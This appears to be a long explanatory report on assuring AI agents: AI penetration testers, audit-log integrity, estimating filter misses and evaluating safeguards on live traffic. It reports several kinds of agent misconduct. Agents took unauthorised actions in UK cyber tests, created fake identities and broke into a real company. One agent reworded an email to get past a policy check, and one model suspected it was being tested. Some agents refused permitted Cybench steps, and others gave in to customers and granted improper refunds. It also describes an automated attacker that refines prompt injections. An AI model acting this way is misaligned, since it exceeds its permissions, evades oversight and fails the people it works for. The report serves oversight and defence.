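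Each finding earns points for severity, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical, plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. Lin and colleagues rewarded difficulty to measure skill, although a client may care more about flaws that are easy to exploit. On severity alone, a different professional comes first with 64 points, and the better version of ARTEMIS is still second with 54. Three other AI agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck early.

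The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 that the paper's abstract gives for a professional. The abstract also says that some versions cost $18 an hour. The $18 version came seventh of the 15 testers, ahead of half the professionals, but almost half of its submissions were invalid. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed the way into the Windows machine that most of the professionals found. But because it relied on text commands, it was able to exploit an old server whose web page would not load in the professionals' browsers.

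The testers' severity ratings were also unreliable. The final ratings differed from the professionals' own for at least 24 of their 69 valid findings, and most of the changes were upwards. One tester gave an informational rating to a directory that exposed 27,000 users, and the final rating was critical. Another rated an exposed database program as critical, and the final rating was low. A manager who fixes only the flaws that a tester rates as critical could therefore leave some of the most serious ones unfixed.

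Lin and colleagues mention several limits. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and with more time the testers might have found more of the same flaws. The IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show which testers a real defence would have caught. The study also had too few testers to compare people with AI agents statistically.

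A researcher watched the AI agents at all times and could stop them, and none left the permitted scope. Such supervision seems necessary. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that UK AISI recorded the 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs in 2026, including creating fake identities and targeting real developers. A shop that hires an AI tester should block the tester's access to everything out of scope, as well as listing the limits in its instructions.

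### How reports age

NIST's 2008 guide suggests that a penetration test once a year may be enough, because tests are expensive and can damage the systems. It recommends cheaper scans in between. A year between tests now looks too long for an AI agent.

Some of the reasons have nothing to do with AI. An old report doesn't cover flaws that became public later, even if the shop has changed nothing. SANS quotes a count of 26 vulnerabilities with CVSS scores above 9 among Microsoft's July 2026 fixes. A tester who checked the shop's software against vulnerability databases in June would probably have missed them all.

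Attacks on the model also change. NIST reports that in CAISI's tests, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks designed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the old ones. AI can now do some of that design work. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI trained an AI attacker that tries out hidden instructions in simulation, observes how the target agent would respond and refines them. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. A developer could have fixed every problem found by those two sources and still have been vulnerable to these attacks.

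In Lin and colleagues' study, $2,000 bought up to ten hours of a professional's time. The same amount would pay for about 110 hours of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS also used models from 2025 or earlier, and part of its weakness was in noticing flaws rather than exploiting them. When the researchers gave it hints about four vulnerabilities that it had missed but people had found, it found each of them at least once. Newer models may need fewer hints. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose site hosts AI models.

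A penetration test report has no precise expiry date, and its parts age differently. A confirmed flaw remains until somebody fixes it, however old the report is. A clean result shows only that those testers found no flaws with the methods of the time, so it loses value as methods improve. Defenders can also use the cheaper AI testers. The shop could run one every month and after each change to the model, the tools or the permissions, and still pay experts once a year to look for what the AI tester misses.

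### A test account that nobody closed

A flaw can also survive for years even when finding it takes no AI and little skill. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a hiring platform where Paradox.ai's chatbot, Olivia, collects job applicants' details. On 30 June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry told McDonald's and Paradox.ai that they had got into the platform after a few hours' work.

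*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the researchers' account on ian.sh, describes two flaws. A login page for Paradox's staff accepted "123456" as both username and password, which gave the researchers administrator access to a test restaurant. From there, a faulty internal interface let them read other applicants' records. They had also tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia, and failed, apparently because it could give only prepared answers. A red team that tested only the chatbot might have rated it highly and missed both flaws.

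The researchers say the personal data of more than 64 million applicants was accessible. They seem to have based this on the number assigned to their own test application, which was about 64 million. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox replies that most of the chat records contained no personal information. It says the researchers downloaded seven records, five of them with personal details, and that nobody else had used the account. The number of people whose data was exposed may therefore be well below 64 million, but Paradox gives no figure.

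In 2019, Paradox announced that it had passed audits against two well-known security standards (*Paradox Receives ISO 27001 And SOC 2 Type II Security Certifications*). It had also commissioned or carried out penetration tests, but none of them found the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) describes the tests as annual, but Paradox's statement doesn't give their frequency or scope.

Paradox said it had tightened its password rules since creating the test account but had never updated that account's password. Nobody had logged in since 2019, and the company admitted that it should have closed the account. When Krebs on Security asked how it could have passed its audits with such practices, Paradox answered that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to its internal security standards, and that this had since changed.

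The answer about contractors doesn't clearly explain the test account. Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted by Communications of the ACM, says that Paradox created the account during its own quality checks in 2019. If he is right, the contractors' standards are irrelevant, and Paradox had about six years to notice the account. The auditors may not be to blame either, because Paradox announced the certificates in February 2019 and may have created the account later.

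Without knowing the scope of the penetration tests, an outsider can't tell whether the testers overlooked the account or never had permission to look for it. They may also have used the wrong method. Radack points out that hands-on testing is less likely to find weaknesses in policy and configuration than examining documents and settings. A list of all accounts, sorted by date of last login, would probably have revealed this one within minutes.

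Other passwords at Paradox were also weak. Krebs on Security reports that malware on a Paradox developer's device had exposed hundreds of passwords, most of them weak and reused, and that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for several large clients' accounts. Paradox says few of the exposed passwords were still valid.

The researchers found no public address for the company's security team and had to email random people. The company disabled the test account's login within two hours of their message and confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both flaws. It has since announced a bug bounty and a public address for its security team.

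### What official guidance asks for

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses that last problem by requiring developers and operators to publish a clear way to report vulnerabilities. The code is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to test the security of every model, application and system before release. Operators, such as the shop, are required to run their own tests before deployment, with the developer's support.

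The code only recommends using independent testers with relevant AI skills and sharing developers' findings with operators. Shared findings would be particularly useful to the shop, because its testers could start from weaknesses the developer already knows about. The code also requires organisations to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. An engineer who followed that rule would not have given the order-lookup tool access to every customer's orders. The code also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and model settings, which would help someone reading an old report see what has changed since the test.

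Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select large financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target that firm, and they attack the live systems behind its critical functions. This is much more realistic than a two-week test on a copy, but three years is a long interval for software that can get a new model within weeks. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments would need to run its own tests in between.

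## How audit logs are recorded and protected

The shop's penetration testers examined its agent for two weeks in March. For every other day, the shop has to rely on its log to find out what the agent did. The payment ledger doesn't show why the refund of 9 April was made, so the shop needs a fuller record of each action.

### What a useful record contains

A full record of that refund might look like this (the details are invented):

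| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 48213, 9 April, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Agent | Refund agent, run 7731, logged in with a credential for customer 5512 only |
| Requested by | Customer 5512, by email |
| Approved by | Employee 27 at 14:31:52, after 48 seconds on the approval page |
| Versions | Agent 4.2, model of 3 February, refund policy 12, filter 9 |
| Input | Fingerprint and storage location of the email and the order record |
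| Proposed tool call | Issue refund |
| Parameters | Order 20417, $180, "parcel not received" |
| Safeguards' decisions | Filter: pass. Refund limit: pass, order total $180 of $200. Approval: required, given |
| Call as executed | Same as proposed |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference 88102 |

Most of these fields correspond to the eight kinds of information that *Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype logging system for agents, records (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). It keeps the proposed call separate from the executed one, so an investigator can see if something changed the request in between. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because that varies between models, may contain private or proprietary material, and the model's developer may forbid customers to log it. This omission can lose useful evidence, such as Apollo's evidence that Astra often suspected a test,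 which came from its written reasoning.

The record also has to show whose authority the agent acted on. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority through up to five layers: the person who makes the request, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool. If all the shop's agents log in to the payment software with the same password, the log can't show which of them issued a refund, or on whose behalf.

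*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. The shop requires a person to approve refunds above $50. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether staff followed that rule, however many entries the log has. An empty field is hardly better, because it could mean that nobody approved the refund or that nobody recorded the approval. The sample entry therefore records both that the refund needed approval and that someone gave it.

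Records of blocked attempts can also help explain an action that later succeeded. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. Nobody could tell from a log of only the final email that the agent may have reworded it to get around the check.

Separate fields make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for a safeguard's decision about a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the searches, so an experienced investigator with a good commercial logging product might see a smaller difference.

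Even a detailed record can miss how well people did their part. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Recording times, such as the 48 seconds in the sample entry, helps a little because an auditor could more easily notice an employee who approved 200 refunds in ten minutes.

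### How a hash chain reveals a change

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually change its old entries as well. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The fingerprint of record number i is

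h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here H is the hash function, r_i is the record, h_(i−1) is the previous record's fingerprint, and || joins the two end to end. Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own record and every earlier one.

SHA-256, a common hash function, is too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. It uses only the refund amount from each record. To get a record's fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first record, it uses 7 as the previous fingerprint. Suppose the shop paid refunds of $20, $180 and $35, and someone later changes the second record to $80.

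| Record | Original calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $20 | 31 × 7 + 20 = 237 | 237 | 237 |
| 2: $180, later $80 | 31 × 237 + 180 = 7,527 | 548 | 448 |
| 3: $35 | 31 × 548 + 35 = 17,023 | 74 | 962 |

The first fingerprint stays the same. The second and third change, although nobody touched the third record. If the log still contains the original fingerprints, an auditor who recalculates them will find a mismatch at the second record. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because changing $180 to $1,177 leaves all three fingerprints as they were.)

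But someone who controls the whole log can also replace the fingerprints. If they write 448 in place of 548 and 962 in place of 74, the new chain is as consistent as the old one. Both the shop and an intruder with full access to the server could do this.

### Copies outside the log

To stop anyone from rebuilding the log undetected, the shop can regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone else. A bank that received 74 on the evening of 9 April would notice if the shop later showed it a log whose fingerprint for that time was 962. The bank needs to keep only the number, not the records. However, this protects only records made before the bank received the number, so an intruder who breaks in at noon the next day can still rewrite that morning's records.

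Write-once storage prevents a record from being changed or deleted after it is saved. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. An outsider has more reason to want a separate copy of the log's fingerprint, because the company could put a different log on a second storage system and present that one instead.

The shop could even keep two logs from the start and show one to the bank and the other to a regulator. Both chains would be internally consistent, so the bank and the regulator would discover the deception only by comparing fingerprints. Publishing the fingerprints where everyone sees the same list solves this. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain. They estimate that publishing one fingerprint per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main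 network. They also say that parties who can agree on a neutral record keeper may be better off with a time-stamping service or a shared public log, and this probably applies to the shop and its bank.

A chain is inconvenient for checking a single refund, because the auditor needs every later record up to the latest outside copy. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four records with fingerprints a, b, c and d:

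- ab = H(a || b) and cd = H(c || d)
- root = H(ab || cd)

The shop gives the root to the bank. To prove that the third record was in the log, it shows the auditor that record and the fingerprints d and ab. The auditor calculates c from the record, then cd, then the root, and compares it with the bank's copy. For a log of 100,000 records, the auditor needs only 17 other fingerprints and never sees the other customers' records. The bank's copy is still necessary because someone who controls the log can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain.

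Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event, which has no later record to expose them. Adding a Merkle tree revealed those changes too, but only the published fingerprints exposed a second version of the log. These results mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics implies. A competent intruder would rebuild the later fingerprints, but the simulated one didn't, so the nine out of ten doesn't estimate how often a chain would catch real tampering.

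### False records and missing records

All these techniques protect a log's integrity, which means that nobody can change a record without leaving a trace. They don't ensure that the records were true when the system wrote them or that the log covers every event, so an auditor has to check both as well.

If an intruder takes over the shop's server and makes it write "approval given" when nobody approved the refund, the chain will preserve the false entry. Falsified transcripts did turn up in July 2026. False statements can also enter a log without an intruder. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a receipt for each decision about an AI request. The prototype takes the model's identity, the user's identity and the time from the program that calls it, without checking them.

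The shop's payment software should record the result of a refund, and its approval system should record who approved it, so that the agent doesn't report on itself. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for groups of agents and robots, each participant signs its own messages with a secret key. A participant can still sign a false message, but the message then counts as evidence against it, provided nobody has stolen its key.

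Records can also go missing without any attack. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a logging system for agents. The log was complete when actions came one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records without an error message when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A company that tested such a log with a single agent would have missed this fault. Jing fixed it by making the processes take turns and wait until each record was on disk, which made each write about 4.5 times slower. The test used one machine and one program, so other systems may lose fewer records or none.

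A hash chain can't reveal that a record is missing if the record disappeared before it got a fingerprint. It also can't reveal an action that never passed through the logging software. If an employee issues a refund on the support team's old admin page, the agent's log remains consistent even though it omits the refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the expected logging software was running, but they haven't built this.

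The shop can look for missing records by comparing the agent's log with one from another system. If the payment software lists 412 refunds for April and the agent's log has 409, someone has to explain the other three. This works only for events that another system also records. For example, the shop can check for missing address lookups only if the order system logs them too.

### What the 2026 studies measured

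A record can also be lost if the system acts before the record is saved. Many programs hand a record to the operating system and carry on while the record is still in memory. If the power fails a moment later, the refund has gone out but the record of it is lost. Beshane measured how much waiting slows the system. Writing and signing a record without waiting took a median of 0.14 milliseconds, and the prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second. Waiting for the storage system to report that it had saved the record took 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 240 per second. Each receipt shows whether the record was safely stored, so a customer who keeps one can later demand to see the matching record.

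A hundredfold drop in capacity is a serious problem for a busy AI service, but 16 milliseconds is negligible for the shop because its agent already takes four or five seconds to reply to an email. The shop should therefore wait for the record before it pays the refund.

The other studies also found short delays, but they measured different things:

| Prototype | What it does for each action | Median delay | Test |
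|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Writes a structured record and adds it to a chain and a Merkle tree | 0.05 ms | Artificial workloads, plus 38 events from real coding agents |
| Beshane's system, without waiting for storage | Checks a simple policy, writes a record and signs a receipt | 0.14 ms | One laptop chip, one policy |
| The same, waiting for storage | As above, with the record saved first | 16 ms | As above |
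| Aegis, as reported by Nian and colleagues | Sends the tool call to a checking service, which allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person, and signs a record | 8.3 ms | 1,000 tool calls |

All of these are research prototypes, and none of the figures comes from a company's live service. Beshane rebuilt the system because the released software didn't reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper. Still, even the longest delay is small compared with the one to 30 seconds that Nian and colleagues give for a typical model response, so speed is a poor reason to leave an agent's important actions unrecorded.

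Nian and colleagues call an agent auditable if its log shows what the agent did, covers every phase of its work, lets an auditor decide whether the agent followed the rules, identifies who was responsible, and is protected against changes. None of the 11 earlier research projects and frameworks they compared fully met all five conditions. Protection against changes and coverage of every phase were the most neglected.

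Nian and colleagues' main evidence about software in use is a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them rated critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence category. The scan is also only indirect evidence about logging, because it looked for security flaws rather than gaps in logging, and a tool that accepts dangerous input can still have an excellent log. Nian and colleagues call the findings a proxy, and argue that projects without basic security are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems plausible, but the scan doesn't test it.

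Aegis, which some of the same researchers built, meets four of the conditions directly. It records the program that made a call, but not always the chain of agents and people behind it. It blocked all 48 attacks in a collection prepared for the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the 48 were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 6%.

If the log is missing, some evidence may survive in the agents' output. In experiments by Nian and colleagues, each agent's text carried a hidden statistical signal that identified the agent behind 82% to 87% of text fragments, in groups of four to six agents. In a harder test with all identifying labels removed, the score for identifying agents was only 21% to 24%. If that score is the share of correct answers, random guessing would do about as well. Identifying an agent also doesn't show whether its action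 followed the rules, so the technique can't replace a log.

These three blocks of evidence all come from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't yet audited one deployed agent from beginning to end.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a system that ranks job applicants probably is.

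Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it once it is in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

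*Article 19* obliges providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26 also sets a six-month minimum for deployers.

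Six months of logs may not be enough to investigate an old flaw. Paradox's forgotten test account existed for about six years before anyone reported it. A company with only the last six months of logs couldn't use them to rule out a break-in during the first five and a half years.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force six days earlier. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026). Du and Chen's statement that the obligation is already in force is therefore misleading.

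Article 12 of the EU AI Act prescribes no file format for logs and, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protection against tampering. They mention a draft format for agents' logs at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft uses a hash chain with optional signatures, but no Merkle trees or public anchoring. It is still a proposal, so companies can't yet treat it as an agreed standard.

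A duty to keep logs also doesn't require anyone to show that safeguards work. A hiring system could comply with Article 12 by recording the relevant events even if its filter missed every attack, and the log would then be useful mainly as evidence of the failure.

### Personal data in the log

A log with enough detail for an investigator also contains a lot of personal data. Customers' emails may include addresses, complaints and details of an illness. The 48 seconds an employee spent on the approval page are also personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep to what they need. Nian and colleagues concede they haven't worked out how to reconcile this requirement with detailed audit records.

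A partial solution is to keep the email's text outside the chain and store only its fingerprint in the chain. The shop can then delete the email without breaking the chain. Beshane's prototype similarly stores fingerprints and a few other details, but no prompts. But a fingerprint isn't always anonymous. If a field contains only a phone number, someone can calculate the fingerprints of all possible phone numbers and look for a match.

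Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 receives three keys and can't work out the others. But the system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting one event's key doesn't permanently erase the event. To erase one customer's email, the shop would have to re-encrypt anything else it wanted to keep from the batch, then destroy the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy the GDPR.

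Deleting the text limits what an auditor can check:

| What the shop kept | What an auditor can check | What the auditor can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Full text and all decisions | Whether the filter and the employee judged the email correctly | Events that nobody recorded |
| Fingerprints and all decisions | Whether the log shows the required checks, and whether an email that the customer provides is the one in the log | Whether the filter was right to let a deleted email through |
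| Payment ledger only | Whether the refund went out | Why it went out |

Contracts can create the same problem. Under a zero-retention contract, a model's developer agrees not to store a client's prompts and the model's answers after processing them. This protects the shop's customers if someone breaks into the developer's systems. But an auditor who doubts the shop's log can't compare it with the developer's copy, and the developer can't search last month's conversations for a newly discovered jailbreak. The shop can usually still keep its own log, since the contract restricts the developer. If the shop also deletes the text, nobody can recheck the filter's past decisions.

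A reasonable compromise is to keep fingerprints and decisions for several years, with customer numbers instead of names, and most of the text for only a few months. The shop could keep the text longer for disputed refunds and for a small random sample of all emails, if data-protection law allows it. The random sample should include emails that the filter let through, because the shop can't use flagged emails alone to estimate how many attacks the filter missed.

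## Measuring safeguards in use

The shop can use a random sample of the emails its filter let through to estimate how well the filter works on real messages. For this estimate, it has to find out from its records whether the filter ran on every session, how many of the flagged sessions were actually harmful, and how many harmful sessions the filter missed.

### Estimating what a filter missed

Suppose the filter flagged 2,000 sessions last year and passed a million. The mail server counted 1,022,000, so 20,000 sessions have no decision from the filter. An engineer finds that the filter timed out on those sessions and the shop's software sent the emails to the agent anyway.

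Staff then review the 2,000 flagged sessions and confirm that 320 were harmful. (So many false alarms are normal when harm is this rare.) Whether 320 is a good result depends on what is in the million sessions that nobody looked at. Reviewers therefore read a random 5% of them, which is 50,000, and find 4 harmful ones. Each of the 4 stands for 20 sessions, so the filter missed about 80:

detection rate = 320 / (320 + 4/0.05) = 320/400 = 80%

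This estimate depends on only four sessions. For a count of 4 rare events, the 95% interval for the expected count is about 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to 22 to 205 misses in the million. The detection rate could therefore be from about 61% to 94%. Even if the reviewers had found nothing, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would have been 60 misses.

If the 20,000 unfiltered sessions were like the rest, about 8 of them were harmful and all of those got through, which would lower the share of harmful sessions stopped from 80% to 78%. The share would fall much further if the filter had timed out in the middle of an attack.

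Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only half of the harmful sessions they read, the filter missed about 160, and its detection rate is 320/480, or about 67%, with a range of 44% to 88%. The shop can measure the reviewers' catch rate by mixing known harmful sessions into the sample without telling them. A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 27% and 73%.

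Wrongly calling a harmless session harmful is just as serious here. One such mistake in every 10,000 sessions would add 5 false finds to the 4 real ones and more than double the estimated number of misses. A second person can check all nine sessions in minutes.

If the filter scores each session, reviewers can concentrate on those it almost flagged. Suppose they read all of the 20,000 highest-scoring passed sessions and find 60 harmful ones, then read a random 30,000 of the other 980,000 and find 1. That one represents about 33 harmful sessions, so the filter missed about 93 in total and its detection rate is about 78%. Reviewers have to scale up each group separately. If they treated all 61 harmful sessions as coming from one random sample of 50,000, they would estimate 1,220 misses and a detection rate of 21%.

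A yearly sample can also hide a short failure. With 4 finds in a year, most months have none, so the reviewers would hardly notice if the filter stopped working for three weeks in June. The shop can detect such a failure by sending a few known attacks through the live filter every day.

### Letting a model read the logs

Reading 50,000 sessions at three minutes each takes 2,500 hours, more than one employee works in a year. Researchers increasingly use language models for this kind of reading. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this, and calls any automated method of finding patterns in logs a "scanner".

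Their example is a test of hacking skills. Cybench is a set of 40 exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and the researchers ran each exercise ten times. The score was unexpectedly low, so they went through the logs:

1. They defined the purpose of the analysis, which was to find out whether the test had worked properly.
2. They put the logs into a searchable database and removed incomplete runs. This left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
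3. They read some of the transcripts. Some agents had declined important steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for words like "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.
4. They narrowed the question to refusals and decided what would count as a sign of one.
5. They built a scanner, in which an LLM sorted each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, some refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.
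6. They validated the scanner by comparing its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples.
7. They used the results to count refusals for each model. They could also have run the refused exercises again.

The scanner chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time, and its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are refusals) with recall (the share of refusals that the scanner flags), and a perfect scanner scores 1.

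The scanner's validation score is less reliable than it looks. Dubois and colleagues say the scanner used GPT-5, but their next sentence attributes the score to Sonnet 4. After reviewing the validation results, they extended the definition of avoidance to cover agents that declare a task unsolvable and give up. They then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set, although transcripts that nobody had used to revise it would have been a fairer test. Refusals are also easier to recognise than, for example, a dishonest refund request, and they were common enough in these logs to affect the score. A scanner with the same error rates would have much lower precision in live traffic, where harm is rare.

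Dubois and colleagues' advice on finding missed cases seems the most useful part for the shop. If a scanner reports only the cases it detects, they recommend that people also sample the cases where it detected nothing, which gives the scanner the same kind of check as the filter. They also recommend that human raters not see the scanner's verdict, that the scanner cite the passages it relies on, and that its owner revalidate it after changing its model.

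### What a pass or fail leaves out

A refusal that counts as a failure makes a model look less capable than it is, and a developer might then conclude that it needs weaker safeguards. This is one of many such errors collected by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They argue that people who rely on a benchmark score make three assumptions that the score can't support by itself:

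| Assumption | Name for the threat | What logs revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the agent's ability | Internal validity | Some agents found the answers to hacking exercises in blog posts. In another benchmark, a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was. |
| The ability carries over to real work | External validity | About half of the solutions that passed a programming benchmark weren't good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. |
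| A capable agent is safe to use | Safety evaluation | Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. |

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests an agent similar to the shop's refund agent. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The researchers measured how often an agent gets the same task right in all five attempts. This measure suits customer service because a company needs an agent that is right every time.

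The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. LLM judges then read the transcripts of failed runs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

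Those two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so half of the benchmark provided almost no information about the agents. However, the judges looked only at failed runs, so they could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that agents passed undeservedly. Looking for undeserved passes might have lowered the corrected average.

The judges caught nearly all the flawed tasks but also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers agreed that 23 were flawed, and it missed 2 others they considered flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which the researchers upheld 24, and missed 1. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same benchmark by hand, and the two groups of human reviewers also disagreed with each other, on 9 of the 50 tasks.

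Kirgis and colleagues expect the objection that someone would still have to check an LLM judge. They reply that spotting one kind of behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that it costs less than running more tests. Their results support using a judge as a first screen if people check what it flags. The judge was wrong about a third of its flags, so it shouldn't decide anything alone.

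In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push the agent into breaking the policy. The log analysis also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, though the two had roughly equal scores on the benchmark. Both models are old, and 13 tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a shop that chose between them by their scores, even correct ones, would have had no warning of the difference.

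### Before and after on live traffic

To learn whether a change to a safeguard helped, an organisation has to measure real traffic before and after the change. OpenAI did this in October 2025, after updating ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

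It compared the model with the version of 15 August. It also ran both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and had clinicians compare the new model with an older one, GPT-4o:

| Area | Fall in bad responses, live traffic | Acceptable responses in the automated test | Fall in bad responses, automated test | Fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings |
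|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

In two of the three areas, the automated test shows a larger improvement than live traffic does. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the new tests around situations where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. OpenAI's jailbreak set has the same bias against older models. OpenAI warns that the tests' error rates don't represent average traffic, which is a good reason to measure live traffic as well.

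Live measurement is difficult because conversations that show signs of a mental health crisis are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 50,000 messages would contain about five. To find enough cases, OpenAI has to use a detection system. The company acknowledges that this system must flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of the serious ones, and that small changes in the method can change the reported numbers a lot.

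OpenAI then judges the responses by the same written guides to good and bad behavior that it uses to train the model. The estimates therefore show mainly that the model got better at what OpenAI was teaching it. OpenAI doesn't report whether users were better off, but it did review its definitions with outside mental health experts, which makes it more likely that meeting those definitions helps users.

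The post gives no absolute rates, sample sizes or margins of error for live traffic. A 65% fall could mean that bad responses went from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. In the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, and for self-harm it attributes the 65% fall to the new model and additional safeguards together. A company can isolate the effect of a new version by giving it to a random half of users first and comparing both halves in the same week. If the company already has good evidence that the new version is safer, it can keep the test short so that the other half gets it soon.

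The clinicians' ratings come closest to an outside check. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. But OpenAI recruited these experts, they rated answers to difficult conversations rather than a sample of live traffic, and they didn't compare the new model with the August version. They also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, whereas two people guessing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking the live estimates.

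OpenAI says that its measurement tools will keep evolving and that later figures may not be comparable with these. A later post describes work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found that everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the new safeguard, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two sets of responses. This is useful evidence about side effects, but again it comes only from the developer.

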